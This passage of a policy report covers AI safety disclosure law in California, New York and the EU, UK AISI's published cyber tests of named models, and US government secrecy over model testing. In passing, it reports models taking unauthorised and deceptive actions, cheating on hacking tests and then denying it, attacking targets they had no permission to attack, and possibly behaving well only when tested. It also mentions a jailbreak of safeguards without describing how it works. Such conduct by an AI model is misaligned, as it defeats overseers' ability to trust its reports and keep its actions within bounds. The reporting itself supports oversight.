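In this example, Northgate, the invented developer whose safeguard failed one time in five, is big enough for all three laws to apply and has signed the EU Code. On 1 February 2027, its biology team finds that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The model has never left the company, and nobody has been hurt. Northgate hasn't decided yet whether to release it.

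| | Incident report | Other notice to an authority | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | A summary, normally within three months, if the finding belongs to an assessment of internal use | A summary of the results by the day of release |
| New York | None | The same, on a schedule the office accepts | The same |
| European Union | None | A Model Report before the model goes on the EU market | A summary at most |

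No incident report is due under California's law. Help with biological weapons is the first danger the law lists under catastrophic risk, but the law requires a report of harm from such a risk, and so far there hasn't been any. The model hasn't deceived anyone either, since it answered the questions it was asked. The 24-hour deadline applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

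Whether the state learns of the result by May depends on how Northgate classifies the test. If the company ran the test to find out what could go wrong when its own staff use the model, the result belongs in the next summary for the Office of Emergency Services. If it ran the test to decide whether to release the model, it could argue that the test was not an assessment of internal use and leave the result out. That argument would be weaker if hundreds of employees already had access to the model, but the office would probably not know that a result had been left out.

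If Northgate releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the release date. It could justifiably redact anything that would help someone make a weapon, but it would struggle to omit the whole finding and still claim to have summarised the results. If Northgate keeps the model for internal use or scraps it, neither state requires it to tell the public anything, though it can't publish a misleading statement about the danger, such as a claim that none of its models could help with such a weapon.

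New York's office could do slightly more. If it received Northgate's summary, it could pass the summary to other government bodies and mention the finding in general terms in its 2028 report.

In Europe, Northgate would have to include the finding in its Model Report, because biological weapons are among the risks that every signatory must assess. It would also have to decide whether the risk was acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and assess it again before launch. So the AI Office would learn about the danger before European customers could use the model. If Northgate launched only in the United States, it would not have to send the office a Model Report. The finding might still lead Northgate to revise its framework. It would then have to send the revised framework to the AI Office, but the framework needn't describe the test that prompted the revision.

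Even a modest outbreak would change Northgate's reporting duties. If someone used the model to make a weapon and people died, the EU deadline would start as soon as Northgate became aware of it. California and New York would require a report if deaths and serious injuries passed 50, when the authorities would be least likely to need Northgate to alert them.

### What employees can disclose

A member of Northgate's biology team who thought the company was hiding the result would have some protection in California. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or gagging "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Such a report could concern an adverse finding well before any harm occurs, so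 the protection covers more than the duty to report incidents does.

Covered employees can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not journalists. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

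Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed whom it protects. An engineer outside the safety team who happens to see the result isn't a covered employee, and neither is a tester at an independent evaluator. But "illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and other employees can still report violations under it. They lack protection mainly when a danger is real but the company hasn't broken any law.

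These employees' disclosures are also confidential. From 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and governor an annual report on the disclosures, again anonymised and aggregated.

New York's final law dropped the whistleblower section that earlier drafts had, as MultiState noted, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects those who go public in limited circumstances, such as when they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted. It is less useful for someone who has seen an alarming result but no breach.

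### Filings and enforcement so far

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers can file their reports and summaries in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether any have. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If she doesn't know after seven months, the public is unlikely to find out before the first annual report.

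SB 53 gives the state few ways to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news stories, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An early dispute fits that prediction. In February 2026 critics alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework, which would violate SB 53. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on a small website, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode said OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan instead of calling its criteria ambiguous. OpenAI does not seem to have been penalized. The dispute also suggests a weakness in requiring companies to follow frameworks they write themselves, since a vague framework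 is harder to violate.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the July hack. The investigation could matter even if OpenAI had no incident to report, because SB 53 also penalizes developers that ignore their own frameworks or mislead the public about the risks. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI now wants a tougher law. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended broader incident reporting.

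New York has no requirements to enforce until January. The European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August, and no fines are known yet under the rules for general-purpose models. Reports to the AI Office are also confidential, so it could be receiving many without outsiders knowing.

### Government testers and the federal government

None of these laws requires UK AISI or CAISI to report its findings. The state laws apply to those who train frontier models, and New York's definition of a "person" includes only individuals and nongovernmental bodies. The EU duties fall on the companies that provide the models. If a government institute had found Northgate's biological weapons result, it could have kept the result secret without breaking any of the three laws, and Northgate's duties would not have changed.

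The California and New York laws both let members of the public report incidents, so an institute or independent evaluator could file a report in either state. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An evaluator would also have to check whether its contract with the developer allowed it to file a report.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. CAISI's testing agreements would override California's reporting rules if they count as such contracts and bar a developer from disclosing certain results. The agreements are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they meet either condition. New York's law has no such exception.

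The federal government poses the larger threat to the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years, but the draft has not become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the different state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal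 standard.

California and New York can each accept a future federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. In New York, developers that choose this option must send the state a copy of every report at the same time as they send it to the federal government. California doesn't require this, so it could approve a federal rule and then stop receiving the reports.

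## The UK institute publishes results on named models: Claude Mythos Preview and after

UK AISI repeatedly published findings on named models in 2026, though no law requires it to. Its best-known report that year is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and held back from general release because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. The institute published its own test results later that month, so readers could compare a developer's account of a dangerous ability with a government's.

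### Two accounts of one model

Anthropic (2026) published its account first, reporting in the system card for Mythos Preview a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A day later it added a list of corrections. It had attributed a quotation from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and it had used an outdated version of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. These errors are small, but the dated list shows readers what has changed, which Google's page of model cards does not.

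The card also contained material that made Anthropic look worse. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, it documented reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions by earlier versions of the model. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also privately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities.

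UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers only hacking, which the institute measured in two ways. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

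Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best.

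If the ten attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is probably the better way to compare the two models, because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

The institute said its test conditions limited what these results show. Its staff had explicitly told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulation had no human defenders and none of the defensive software that companies often use, and it didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

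Mythos Preview also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of industrial control systems. The institute warned against taking much comfort from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The model's results were also still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

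| | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | A "striking leap" in scores, with hacking abilities too dangerous for general release | A "step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly |
| Harmful behaviour | Unauthorised actions by earlier versions | Not covered |
| Response | Restricted access and a programme to fix software | Advice to organisations on basic security |

The two accounts don't contradict each other, but the institute's is calmer and gives readers more practical advice. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It published both the scores and their limits, which let journalists draw different conclusions. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the successful takeovers. Quinn, in *Is Mythos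 as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, put more weight on the open question about well-defended systems.

The institute did not say when Anthropic had given it the model or whether Anthropic had read a draft. It also did not say which version it had tested, and the version turned out to matter.

### A stronger version and an outside review

On 13 May the institute reported results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had finished that simulation before.

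*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, helps explain the difference by distinguishing an "early" version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger "April" version that Project Glasswing's members received on 7 April. The institute's first report seems to describe the early version. If so, for about four weeks the only public government figures understated what those companies' version could do. The institute may not have had the stronger version in April, but it could have told readers which one it had.

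Epoch AI published its review on 11 June to settle whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI found this roughly true of the early version.

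Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Finding new flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence on it was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

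Epoch AI concluded that the alarm was more than hype. The jump in exploiting flaws was real, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. That jump seems enough to justify a restricted release, because someone who has a list of known but unpatched flaws can do a lot of damage without finding new ones.

The review doesn't fully confirm the institute's results, though, because it relies on them. UK AISI's simulations and a test that Anthropic designed were among the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead. Epoch AI also had to read many of the institute's scores off published graphs. It could not use the new Cooling Tower result because the institute had reported how many attempts succeeded but not the average number of steps. A table of raw scores would have fixed this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

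### When the institute names a model

In May 2024 the institute published test results without naming the models. By 2026 it was routinely naming them, but it still publishes some findings in aggregate. It doesn't seem to have a public rule for when to do which, so readers have to infer its reasons from what it has released.

The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report combines tests of many models to show how quickly abilities are changing. Its estimates of growth in hacking ability also combine results from many models, and are based on how long a task models can complete. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised that to 4.7 months. It then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded"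 the faster trend.

A trend like this is more useful than any single score to someone planning next year's defences. It can also draw on results that the institute couldn't publish separately. But an average can hide a developer whose model is particularly dangerous.

In July 2026 the institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The result is important here because it covers all five models, which means that no single company's training was to blame. Cheating also creates a problem for testers, because a score overstates a model's ability if nobody notices the cheating. Someone choosing between the five would still need each model's cheating rate, because the headline does not distinguish a model that cheats constantly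 from one that cheats occasionally.

The institute names the model when it reports on a single new one. On 28 September 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, along with a longer technical report. GPT-6 Astra was then OpenAI's most advanced model, and the institute had tested it before its release. In hacking tests run entirely in simulation, the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

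AISI published another report on named models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on 1 December. The institute built a harder simulated network for these tests, called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way in, but both Astra models solved it. This partly answers the institute's own complaint about its April test, that the simulated networks were too easy.

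In both reports on the Astra models, the institute said it had switched off safeguards against hacking. It also said the December results do not describe the publicly available models. Disclosing this is good practice, and xAI's comparison of Grok with a version of Claude that refused the tasks shows what can go wrong without it. In December, the institute also published a report on monitoring AI systems.

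The developer still tends to speak publicly about a model before the institute does, as in 2024. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview before the institute reported on it, and the institute's report on GPT-6 Astra appeared 25 days after OpenAI released the model. It is reasonable for the institute to wait for a developer's announcement, since the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret. But people could use GPT-6 Astra for more than three weeks before they could read the institute's findings.

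### The White House request

This work depends on developers giving the institute access to their models, which it could no longer count on in September 2026. Around the start of that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations without submitting it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been absent from Anthropic's testing before a release.

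Anthropic did not say that anyone had told it to leave the institute out. It wrote that it was working with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access "as quickly as possible". It had good reason to be careful. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous generation of the model over the summer because of concerns that users could get around its safeguards, and had later lifted the ban. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

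Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) collected the responses.

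| Party | What it said in September |
|---|---|
| Senior US official, unnamed | The US reviews new models first so that it can secure its own systems before partners get them |
| White House | No reply to Politico or Bloomberg |
| Anthropic | No comment to Politico on the request |
| OpenAI | No comment to Bloomberg |
| UK Cabinet Office, before Politico's story | The institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" |
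| Henry de Zoete, the institute's director | Acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model |

The unnamed official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough to leave UK AISI time to test it, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Nobody has published the text of the request, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

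The request may also have affected models other than Mythos 5.1. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connected the request to these models, although neither company confirmed withholding them. Once a model is on sale, the institute can use it like any other customer. But by then it has lost the chance to warn the developer before launch, and it still needs the developer's help to test the model with the safeguards off.

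On paper, the White House wanted a delay rather than a ban, but even a short delay can rule out testing before release, because the American review might end only days before the launch. CAISI had stopped publishing its test results in June, so a model that only American agencies had tested might have reached users with no public government findings.

Testing by both countries at the same time would have met most of the American concern without Britain losing its turn. The concern is reasonable, because a model that can break into networks may also be able to break into American government systems, and it makes sense to check those systems before giving the model to more people. But the British testers are a small group working for a close ally, they were already handling such models, and the American and British institutes had tested models jointly in 2024.

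### The reversal in October

The arrangement lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, and The Straits Times ran a Reuters story on the news, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to models and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

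The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards disabled, according to its December report, which suggests that OpenAI has kept cooperating. It is less clear whether Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1. The public learned of the request and its withdrawal from newspapers and British officials. The White House published no document on either, so little prevents the administration from making the same request again.

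### Whether the need for access softens the reports

Critics of voluntary testing often argue that an institute will go easy on a developer that can deny it access. That incentive is real, but whether UK AISI has acted on it is harder to establish.

Mythos Preview is a poor test of the argument because the institute's finding suited Anthropic. A high hacking score supported the company's decision to restrict the model and was good publicity for the model's capabilities. Where the institute differed from Anthropic, it sounded less alarmed.

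GPT-6 Astra is a better test because the finding must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. Its new model attacked without permission more often than its predecessors, and the institute put both the model's name and the finding in the report's title. The institute published the report four days after Politico's story, when it didn't know whether OpenAI would give it another model. It had done the testing weeks earlier, so the request can't have influenced the results, but it could have delayed the report or chosen a vaguer title.

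The institute has also disagreed with Anthropic. In August it published a report on unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during an incident in its own testing, and in October it published a second investigation on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models could tell they were being tested. The second explanation is much less comforting, since a model that behaves well only when it spots a test may behave badly in ordinary use. The institute made the disagreement public less than two weeks after Narayan had announced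 that its access was safe.

Some evidence points the other way. The institute said nothing about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, when Google wouldn't say whether it had given the institute the model. In its statement about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office praised the relationship with Anthropic and didn't mention that a model was missing, although de Zoete did acknowledge it. This looks like ordinary government caution, but the institute belongs to a department that wants good relations with AI companies and has a say in what the institute publishes.

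The larger problem is that the institute could soften its findings in ways outsiders can't see, by dropping one, holding it for a month or folding it into an aggregate. Outsiders can inspect only the published reports, which would look candid even if the institute had shelved several worse ones. So the record since April is decent evidence that the institute does not soften the named reports it publishes, but much weaker evidence about what it leaves out. The institute could easily improve this evidence by stating in each report when it received the model, whether the developer read a draft, and what changes the developer asked for.

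The pressure in September came from the White House, and there is no sign that it was a response to anything the institute had published. This exposed a weakness in the usual version of the argument, which assumes that the developer decides whether to grant access. Less critical reports on OpenAI and Anthropic would not have protected the institute. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would give it more leverage over developers, but that right would be harder to use against an American company whose own government had told it to wait.

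## The United States stops publishing its test results in June 2026

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, according to the Wall Street Journal. CAISI has since released reports on three Chinese models but none on American models. That summer, the administration also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because of a finding that outsiders could not inspect. It finished a framework for testing new models but then refused to release it.

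### The May agreements and the deleted page

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Chris Fall replaced him.

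On 5 May the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but later that month it deleted the announcement from its website. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relayed a Reuters report, the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's site, which left out the specifics. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion to Reuters.

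CAISI continued testing models, and deleting the page that announced the agreements did not cancel them. But the terms were already private, so the announcement contained most of what the public knew about the agreements.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how strict a federal testing programme should be and whether developers should have to take part. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft.

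Most of the order concerns the security of government networks and important infrastructure. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and it gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

- Develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- Design a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government early access.

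The 30 days run up to the date a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. The order offers developers confidentiality and nondisclosure terms in return for access. It also states that nothing in the section authorises requiring a licence to release a model.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian government networks in charge. They need only consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

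It is less clear who decides which results to share. The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, takes this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. The sentence could also mean only that the director decides which models are covered, because the text just before it requires the agencies to "determine" a threshold. The second reading seems more natural, but the difference matters little to the public.

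Nobody can publish the results of a classified process until they are declassified, and the order names only developers and researchers as possible recipients. But the process covers only hacking, and CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers. The order does not require CAISI to stop publishing its unclassified work.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had separately told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. The Journal connected the pause to worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo summarised the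 story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

The instruction itself isn't public, so its scope has to be inferred from what CAISI has released since. The list of publications kept by NIST includes five relevant items:

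| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | 17 July | A Chinese model from Z.ai |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | July | A Chinese model from Moonshot AI |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After the model's release on 14 August | A Chinese model from Z.ai |
| Practices for incident readiness and response | After the centre's autumn renaming | General guidance |
| Draft practices for evaluating uplift | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 | General guidance |

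The claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", made in an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November, is therefore too broad. It is correct for American models, because none of these publications is a report on one.

American models appear in CAISI's reports on Chinese models, but only for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can learn something about the American models from these comparisons, but CAISI chose them to explain a Chinese model, so a weakness that only an American model had would have no obvious place in the report.

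Even before June, CAISI had published little about American models. Its last published assessments of named American models were the joint tests with Britain in late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The June instruction made it harder for CAISI to start reporting regularly on American companies, which it had not been doing.

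There are fairly ordinary reasons for treating Chinese models differently. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could test it without the company's permission or a promise of confidentiality. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. A critical report on a Chinese competitor is politically convenient too, but CAISI (2026) also reported strengths. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

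CAISI seems to have stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models censor content or agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which the Action Plan specifically asked it to check. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, complained in August that CAISI no longer published these results. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with his complaint, as they cover the model's abilities, safeguards and security but do not mention censorship.

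The halt may have been broader in June and then relaxed. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, three weeks after Budd wrote to the White House asking for publication to resume. There is no evidence that his letter prompted the release. The Journal also described the halt as a pause while the order was being implemented. If so, the completion of the testing framework by its 1 August deadline would have been a natural time to lift it, but no report on an American model followed.

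### The Fable 5 directive

In the week that the Journal reported the halt, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with extra safeguards for general use. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 under export controls in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Axios reported. The government had not published a test result to support the controls.

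The directive barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. That included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off all its customers from both models to make sure it complied. A company with so many users can't easily check everyone's nationality overnight, so in practice the ban affected U.S. citizens too. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

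Most public information about the alleged flaw comes from Anthropic. In a statement that evening, the company said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass, or "jailbreak", the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A US official confirmed that the directive existed.

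This is an odd way for the public to learn of an adverse finding. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, and the government, which made the accusation, published no evidence to check Anthropic's description against. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the company couldn't properly check the evidence either.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. He told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to AP (2026). He added that "pretty much nobody" in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

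Stamos's judgement deserves some weight, but it can't replace the evidence. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, and the government may have had other information. Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, so his conclusion would be surprising if the bypass unlocked the full hacking ability of a Mythos-class model, and much less so if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic claimed. Outsiders can't tell which it was without knowing what the bypass allowed people to do.

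The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", but the public did not learn what that work was. Fable 5 was still offline. Mythos 5 was the more powerful model, but a bypass matters less in a model restricted to a few vetted organisations than in one open to everyone. The administration later lifted the ban.

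Anthropic has since made it easier to report such flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the change. Anyone can now report a hacking-related bypass of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe these bypasses are. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when the only public description of the problem was "narrow".

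### A quieter restriction on OpenAI

The administration handled OpenAI's next model more gently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House had asked the company to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it gave access to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers it did not name.

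OpenAI's public assessment sounded less worrying. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. The government had previewed the model's abilities, but the public had no government result to compare with OpenAI's. UK AISI had published such a result for Mythos Preview in April.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

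Neither intervention relied on the new framework, which didn't exist yet. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, but it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and Lutnick used one of them, export controls. A developer could therefore join a voluntary testing scheme knowing that the government could use compulsory powers if it disliked the result.

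### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official said the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House kept it private and would not say who had seen it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and the thresholds for covered models were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

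This gave those three companies an advantage over developers that had not seen it, because a company that knows how the review works can plan a launch around it and prepare the right documents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the document published. Open-source developers also have more at stake in the rules, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

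CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. By then the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The government soon produced 132 pages from the White House science office. Gary Marcus (2026) shared them on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and found that officials had blacked out almost everything. He learned little except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

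Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but it did not produce the framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined in a letter to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop CAISI's reports, leads that office.

The Act exempts classified information, but that exemption shouldn't cover an unclassified document. The exemptions for trade secrets and internal deliberations could justify withholding companies' comments or early drafts. They are a weaker basis for withholding a finished policy, although a court might have to settle the question.

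### The case for secrecy

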